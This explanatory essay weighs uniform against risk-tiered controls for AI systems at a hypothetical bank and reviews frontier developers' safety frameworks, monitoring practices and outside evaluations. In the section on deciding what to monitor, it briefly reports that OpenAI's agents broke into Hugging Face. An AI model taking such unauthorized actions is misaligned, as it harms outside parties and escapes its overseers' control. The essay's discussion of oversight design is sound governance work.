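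The last column leads to the opposite advice, and it is the basis of a reply by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012). Meng pointed out that a terrorist who means to destroy a plane passes the checkpoint with a bomb only once. Guards therefore have the best chance of stopping him if they search only the riskiest people. In Meng's example, with 880 travellers and 220 searches, the terrorist gets through 75 per cent of the time under uniform searching, 34 per cent under the square-root rule and 15 per cent if guards search the 220 riskiest people.

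Meng also found a slip in the formula, which can produce search rates above 100 per cent. With 200 searches per round in the table's example, the formula gives each of the ten riskiest travellers 1.8 searches per pass. The remedy is to search those travellers every time and divide the remaining searches among the others in proportion to the square root of their risk.

Uniform searching looks much better if the threat passes many times. As the number of passes grows, the policy that leaves the smallest chance of escape gets closer to searching everyone equally. An ideal policy would still do better, but guards would have to know each person's exact risk, whereas they can search uniformly without knowing anything about anyone.

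For AI, the case for uniformity therefore depends on when a check happens. A review before launch resembles the bomber's single pass, because a scoring model that gets through can start refusing people the next day. Northgate should therefore use its scarce reviews on the systems that look most dangerous. Sampling outputs every month gives it many chances to find a fault, so it can spread the samples more evenly and still catch most persistent problems. It still shouldn't wait long to check a system that could do great harm in a month.

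Neither calculation allows for an opponent who reacts. If guards rarely search elderly travellers, a terrorist group can recruit one. When every traveller could do equal damage, an attacker will choose whichever kind guards search least, so the guards' best defence is to search all kinds equally. When some kinds could do more damage, guards should search those more. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 by corrupting Northgate's scoring model and 10 by corrupting its summarizer. If Northgate's checks stop 90 per cent of attacks on the scoring model, the attacker expects to gain 10 from either, even if nothing protects the summarizer. But if an attacker can reach the scoring model through the summarizer, breaking into the summarizer also gains 100, so it needs equally strong protection.

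### Logins and surgical checklists

Attackers often move from one account to another, which is a good reason for requiring everyone to use *multi-factor login*, where the user needs a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key. In 2023, Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that multi-factor login reduced the risk of a break-in by about 99 per cent among the business accounts they studied. The true effect may be smaller, because Microsoft sells the system and the study did not assign accounts to it at random.

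Suppose an attacker tries all 1,000 of Northgate's staff accounts and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each one that has only a password. If multi-factor login reduces that chance by 99 per cent, to 0.05 per cent, Northgate can expect 0.5 break-ins when every account uses it. If the bank exempts ten accounts because their owners do nothing important, it can expect almost 1. Those ten accounts add about as much risk as the other 990 combined, while including them would take ten people a few extra seconds per login. A uniform control is clearly right here because software enforces it, it works equally well on every account, and each exemption endangers the rest of the bank.

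Surgical checklists are also cheap and suit almost every operation, but they depend on people to carry them out. A 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams confirmed details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

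Ontario then required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the outcomes of operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, differences small enough to be due to chance.

The two results may both be right. The eight hospitals introduced the checklist with training and local leadership, and some of them had more room to improve, since their patients' death rate was about twice Ontario's. The study of them also had no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but staff may have ticked the boxes without stopping to talk. The Ontario study's margin of error also leaves room for a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, so it doesn't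 prove that checklists are useless. A firm that copies a successful control should therefore also copy how people introduced and used it, and measure the results again, because the same control may achieve much less elsewhere.

### Which AI controls suit every use?

A control is a good candidate for uniform use if it works without anyone knowing how dangerous a system is, requires few resources, and doesn't get worse when it covers more systems. Common AI controls differ a good deal on these points.

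| Control | Does it work without knowing the use? | What happens if every system gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in an inventory | Yes | A few minutes' work per system |
| Activity logs | Yes, though someone must know what to look for | Software doesn't tire, but the logs may hold private information |
| Access limits | Yes, if every new tool starts with little access | Some teams wait for permissions they need |
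| Incident reporting | Yes | Almost no work until something goes wrong |
| Bias audit | No, it needs decisions about people and groups to compare | Most audits have nothing to measure |
| Expert review | No, the expert has to understand the setting | Each system gets less of the expert's time |

With the starting values in the earlier model, sorting by risk is worthwhile only if a control costs more than about 3,500 per use. An inventory entry costs far less than that, while an independent validation costs 10,000.

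The first four controls also help when a rating is wrong. If a manager uses Northgate's summarizer in a disciplinary hearing, the log will record the meeting and the employee can report a mistake in the notes. Incident-reporting laws help less with a system like this because the EU's AI Act and a California law on advanced models require developers to report only the most serious incidents, according to TIME. An internal channel can accept reports of minor incidents, which may be the first sign that staff are using a tool for something new.

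These controls are weak on their own. A complete log of the scoring model's refusals contains the evidence of discrimination, but someone has to compare the groups to find it. Logging everything also creates a store of confidential conversations that someone could steal or a manager could use to watch staff, so Northgate might record less detail for low-risk tools.

A bias audit, by contrast, can show that the scoring model rejects too many applicants from one neighbourhood, but the summarizer doesn't select anybody, so an auditor would have no selection rates to compare.

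### Tools without a fixed purpose

The case for uniform controls is strongest for general-purpose tools, because nobody can list their uses in advance. Suppose Northgate's staff have 100,000 conversations a month with an office assistant, and 100 of them, scattered among ordinary emails and summaries, affect a decision about a customer or a colleague. If Northgate rates the assistant low-risk, those 100 get no special protection. If it rates the assistant high-risk and has people review every conversation, the reviewers will soon stop reading properly.

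Software that masks personal details, as FinCo's internal platform did, protects the 100 conversations without anyone having to find them. So does a rule that the assistant cannot change customers' records. Similarly, the hospitals began treatment before anyone knew who the carriers were. But neither safeguard would show whether the assistant gave a manager fair advice about whom to dismiss. To check that, Northgate still has to identify the conversations that matter and have someone read them.

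A low legal rating is little help here because the AI Act's minimal-risk tier covers every system not in another tier (*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

### Do AI incidents come from low-risk uses?

If most AI harm came from systems that organizations had rated low-risk, that would be a strong argument for uniform controls. The figures closest to this come from a tracker that applies the AI Act's four risk tiers to reports in the public AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, 5 per cent of the reported incidents would fall under the Act's bans and 26 per cent in its high-risk tier, which leaves 69 per cent for the two lower tiers. An earlier version of the repository's *AI Incident Tracker* gave 3 and 35 per cent, which left 62 per cent.

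The incident data don't show that low ratings cause most of the harm. Around half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and the tracker attributed 57 per cent of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors. A criminal who fakes a director's voice to steal money isn't subject to an organization's AI controls, so neither uniform nor tiered controls would have stopped him. The tracker's labels also reflect how the law would classify a system after something went wrong, rather than how any organization had rated it beforehand.

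News reports probably also exaggerate the share of incidents from lower tiers, because journalists report on faked videos of politicians but rarely on wrongly refused loans. People then submit only some of the reported incidents to the database.

Even a correct count of incidents would need to be compared with the number of uses in each tier. Suppose banned and high-risk uses make up 10 per cent of all AI uses and cause 31 per cent of incidents. Each of those uses would be about four times as likely to cause an incident as a use in the lower tiers, so it would make sense to check them more. The count would be evidence against the tiers only if banned and high-risk uses made up 31 per cent or more of all uses. Nobody has a reliable figure for that share, and a simple count also gives a fake advertisement the same weight as a wrongful arrest.

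The labels are uncertain because a language model assigns them. MIT's team reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. Other studies have found the task harder. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 54,386 incidents collected from news reports. In a test, the model matched the experts' risk level only 54 per cent of the time, although it was right 94 per cent of the time about whether the incident happened before or after launch. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which used made-up scenarios, an automated system recognized 88 per cent of the high-risk cases but only 29 per cent of the minimal-risk ones. The line between limited and minimal risk was often unclear. Because the 69 per cent figure combines those two tiers, confusing them matters less than misjudging whether a system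 is high-risk.

A better test would start from the ratings organizations gave their systems before any incident. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) uses a related method, comparing the risks developers listed for their models with the harms later reported in the news. A regulator could ask a sample of firms for each system's original rating, its use at the time of any incident and the number of systems in each tier. If low-rated systems caused harm mostly after staff found new uses for them, logs and access limits for every system would be more useful than stricter reviews before launch. If they caused harm while being used as their rating forms described, the raters would be at fault.

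## How can controls fit the risk and still be easy to check?

Logs and access limits suit every AI system, but expert reviews and bias audits suit only some. A firm that uses both kinds of control needs a method for deciding which systems get the expensive ones. An auditor has to be able to check that method, and a nervous reviewer has to be able to defend it. The firm can leave less to the reviewer's judgement, or test her judgement afterwards.

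### Leaving less to judgement

The most familiar design is a uniform floor, a minimum set of controls for every tool, and most of the banks that MAS examined had one. Northgate's floor might consist of an inventory entry, a named owner, an activity log and limited access, all of which software can check overnight. A reviewer who rates a tool low can show that it still has these controls, which gives her some protection from blame. The floor gives Northgate less protection from liability, because good logs for a meeting-notes tool won't help if an applicant sues over the scoring model.

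The minimum set of controls tends to grow until it becomes the twenty-page file, because each department can think of one more item that every system ought to have. Software can reduce the work these controls require. A healthcare organization studied by van der Meulen and colleagues put proxy software in front of its language models to log every interaction, check outputs for invented facts and filter out policy violations. The briefing doesn't give the number of errors this catches.

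Northgate still has to decide which systems get more than the floor. Instead of a scored questionnaire, it could ask three questions of fact:

1. Does anyone use the output in a decision about a person's job, credit or care?
2. Can the system change records or move money by itself?
3. Do customers deal with it directly?

A yes to question 1 or 2 puts a system in the high tier, and a yes to question 3 alone puts it in the medium tier. This places the scoring model, the chatbot and the summarizer in tiers that match their risk. An auditor can check the answers against each system's permissions and users, and the head of lending has little to dispute. The EU and Colorado also start with a system's purpose when classifying its risk.

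Such questions cover too many uses. An email assistant falls in the high tier if an underwriter uses it to summarize an applicant's letter. Northgate could count only outputs that "substantially" influence a decision, which would fit the risk better but be easier to evade. New York's hiring law has a similar test, and an employer can escape it by slightly reducing a tool's weight in the decision.

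Recorded exemptions could move the email assistant out of the high tier. Every system starts in that tier and stays there until somebody signs a reason for moving it down, so if a team forgets this step, its system gets too much control instead of too little. Auditors can concentrate on the exemptions. The EU's exemption for systems with minor roles works this way. But a signed exemption is the kind of written risk judgement that lawyers fear, so it should describe how staff use the system and avoid weighing costs against injuries.

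People may avoid asking for exemptions if there is a less visible way to avoid a control. Few US federal agencies requested waivers, while some lowered a tool's risk rating. A reviewer who fears blame can also refuse every request, which would make the policy uniform again. Northgate could let an exemption take effect unless the reviewer objects, with reasons, within ten days.

A committee can also approve a whole category in advance, such as "summaries of internal meetings, made with an approved tool and never used in personnel decisions". The committee then takes the blame if the rating is wrong. If defining the category takes 40 hours and a single review takes four, the category saves time from the eleventh use. Teams will probably stretch the description to cover new uses, so the exclusions need as much care as the rest of the definition. Northgate could search the summarizer's logs for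 words like "grievance" to find meetings that fall outside the category.

### Three tiers in a regulated organization

Van der Meulen and colleagues briefly describe another highly regulated organization that combined several of these ideas. High-risk projects went to a full committee. Medium-risk projects could use self-service platforms with controls already set up. Teams with low-risk projects went ahead on their own with approved tools.

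The organization used short intake forms to route proposals. Reviewers could read the forms at any time, so a simple proposal didn't have to wait for a monthly meeting as it did at FinCo. The organization also required periodic checks of whether a project's risk had changed. One leader promised to revisit a project after twelve months if it "really grows legs". As the organization learned what worked, it merged committees and closed those it no longer needed.

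This arrangement addresses most of what went wrong at FinCo, but the briefing doesn't report how long proposals waited, how many ratings were wrong or whether any low-risk project caused harm. In CISR's earlier research, organizations with well-developed minimal policies made complex decisions in half the time, but that finding doesn't show whether the decisions were safe. The briefing's advice to track decision times alongside risk incidents is sensible, though a firm that decides quickly and never discovers its incidents would look successful on both measures.

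A different financial firm placed a risk officer inside its data platform team from the first day, and the team later passed a full audit with no findings. An officer who attends every meeting knows how people really use a system. She may also come to want the launch as much as her colleagues do, so someone outside the team should check her ratings.

### Random checks and re-rating

Suppose Northgate has 200 low-rated uses, ten of them wrongly rated, and a reviewer who didn't set the ratings re-examines 20 at random. The probability that she picks none of the ten is

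(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

Each factor is the chance that one more of the ten is among the 180 uses she does not check. She therefore has about a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. If she recognizes a wrong rating only half the time, her chance of finding one falls to about 40 per cent. Drawing a new sample of 20 every quarter would raise her chance of picking at least one to almost 99 per cent over a year.

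Random checks are much worse at finding a single mistake. If the scoring model were the only misrated use, a sample of 20 would have a 10 per cent chance of including it. Northgate needs the factual questions to catch such a mistake and could use the random checks to learn whether its ratings are generally reliable.

The results can also protect reviewers. If one of a reviewer's low ratings leads to harm, she can point to several years of checks showing, for example, that 2 per cent of her low ratings were wrong when the firm had accepted 5 per cent. An auditor can use the same figure. Managers could still bias the results by choosing easy cases or warning teams in advance, so software should draw the sample and somebody outside the business line should examine it.

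Scheduled re-rating deals with uses that change after approval, such as the summarizer that is later used in a disciplinary hearing. Its weakness is that a busy team will press the "no change" button every year without checking. Northgate could fill in part of the form from its logs and move the re-rating earlier when a new department starts using a tool. The person who re-rates a use should choose a rating before seeing the old one, because she may otherwise anchor on it.

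### How frontier developers tie safeguards to capability

Companies that build the most advanced AI models face the same problem with much higher stakes. Many of them have published safety frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. For cybersecurity, they work roughly as follows:

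| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws | Security controls during development, and strong safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

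Automated tests give a first indication of a model's level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results, can ask for deeper tests, and recommends whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also used to have "low" and "medium" levels, but removed them because they had played no part in its work.

OpenAI had to use the upper level in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI applied its strictest security to work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It had already paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, remained on hold.

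However, some Astra training continued. The 2025 framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but it did not define that standard, so outsiders could hardly tell whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. A risk tier works better if its controls are ready before any system reaches it.

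OpenAI also changed how it decides what to monitor, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, but it now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model above a set capability level uses tools. Whether a model has tools is an observable fact, so this rule leaves less to judgement. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

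### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 per cent, and no company scored above 34 per cent. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, so a lack of known methods does not fully explain the low scores.

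Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Companies have a legal reason to write this way, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and it is hard to prove that a company failed to consider a pause. Vague wording therefore protects frontier developers much as avoiding written risk judgements protects Northgate.

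The scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the third-placed company. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a mixture of fixed and flexible commitments:

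| Commitment | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Fixed |
| Pay a third party to check about once a year that it followed its main procedures | Fixed |
| Get an outside review when it heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model | Fixed |
| Reach goals for security, alignment and other safeguards | Public targets, which it grades itself and can change |
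| Meet its recommendations for the whole industry | No promise to do so alone |

An outsider can check most of the fixed commitments by looking at dates. Anthropic could meet all of them while its safeguards fell behind, and it says the yearly check will cover procedures, not outcomes. Power describes this drift towards auditable work. But the public targets can be specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one of them, which was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match the work of the outsiders it pays to do this.

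The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

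OpenAI's 2025 framework is similarly flexible. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that it says so publicly and that it remains more protective than the rival. More recently it has leaned towards firmer rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would set a uniform minimum for the most dangerous kind of work, but OpenAI was still writing the rules.

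### Outsiders who test the rating

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why somebody outside the company should test its ratings. A model can cross the threshold if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration below that. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, then examined the private evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

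Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. Anthropic's plan for that threshold did not include a pause, so a flexible policy can also lead to more caution than the written plan requires.

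METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the reasons for them, much as Northgate's customers have to trust its auditor.

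Northgate doesn't need an evaluator of that kind, because a certification auditor could draw 20 low-rated uses, answer the three factual questions again and report how many ratings were wrong. An auditor with a year's experience of AI could probably do this, and it would take much less time than redoing a scored questionnaire. Large customers could ask for the same error rate instead of asking whether a person reviews every output.

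Regulators would have the harder task of accepting lighter controls in writing. The FATF's revised standard and Texas's safe harbour partly do this, but a reviewer needs a text that states which control is enough for a given kind of use. Without one, Northgate's lawyer can always recommend another check. The text should also commit the regulator to asking a firm to correct an honest misrating before considering a penalty. The US banking regulators came close to providing such a text in their 2026 guidance on models, but they left out generative AI.

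Outside pressure may be needed to make frontier developers adopt some controls, because each company fears that a rival will do less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has already taken some of these steps and would gain if its competitors had to take them too.

### Does this just rebuild the old bureaucracy?

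A floor, factual questions, exemptions, approved categories, random checks and re-rating could easily add up to a scheme as complicated as the uniform policy they replace. The individual parts of FinCo's reforms were sensible too. New laws also add paperwork. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, alongside the one it uses to manage its most serious risks.

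Such a scheme can be inexpensive to run, and most teams would only have to answer the three questions. Suppose that answering them costs Northgate 50 per use and a random check costs 1,000. For 200 low-rated uses, the initial rating, 20 random checks and one re-rating would cost 40,000. Giving all 200 the review from the earlier model, at 10,000 each, would cost 2 million.

The objection is stronger where the parts overlap. A firm can use factual questions, exemptions and approved categories to decide which tools get lighter controls, but if it uses all three, it will soon have a tool that qualifies under one and fails another. Northgate could start with the floor, the three questions and a quarterly random check, and add exemptions only if the questions put too many harmless tools in the high tier.

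It would also have to remove steps that don't help, but managers may avoid doing so for fear of blame. If every step expired after two years, somebody would have to justify keeping it. Random checks need a different test, because a year in which they find no wrong ratings may mean that they are deterring people or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Northgate could test whether she is still looking by planting a few wrong ratings for her to catch.
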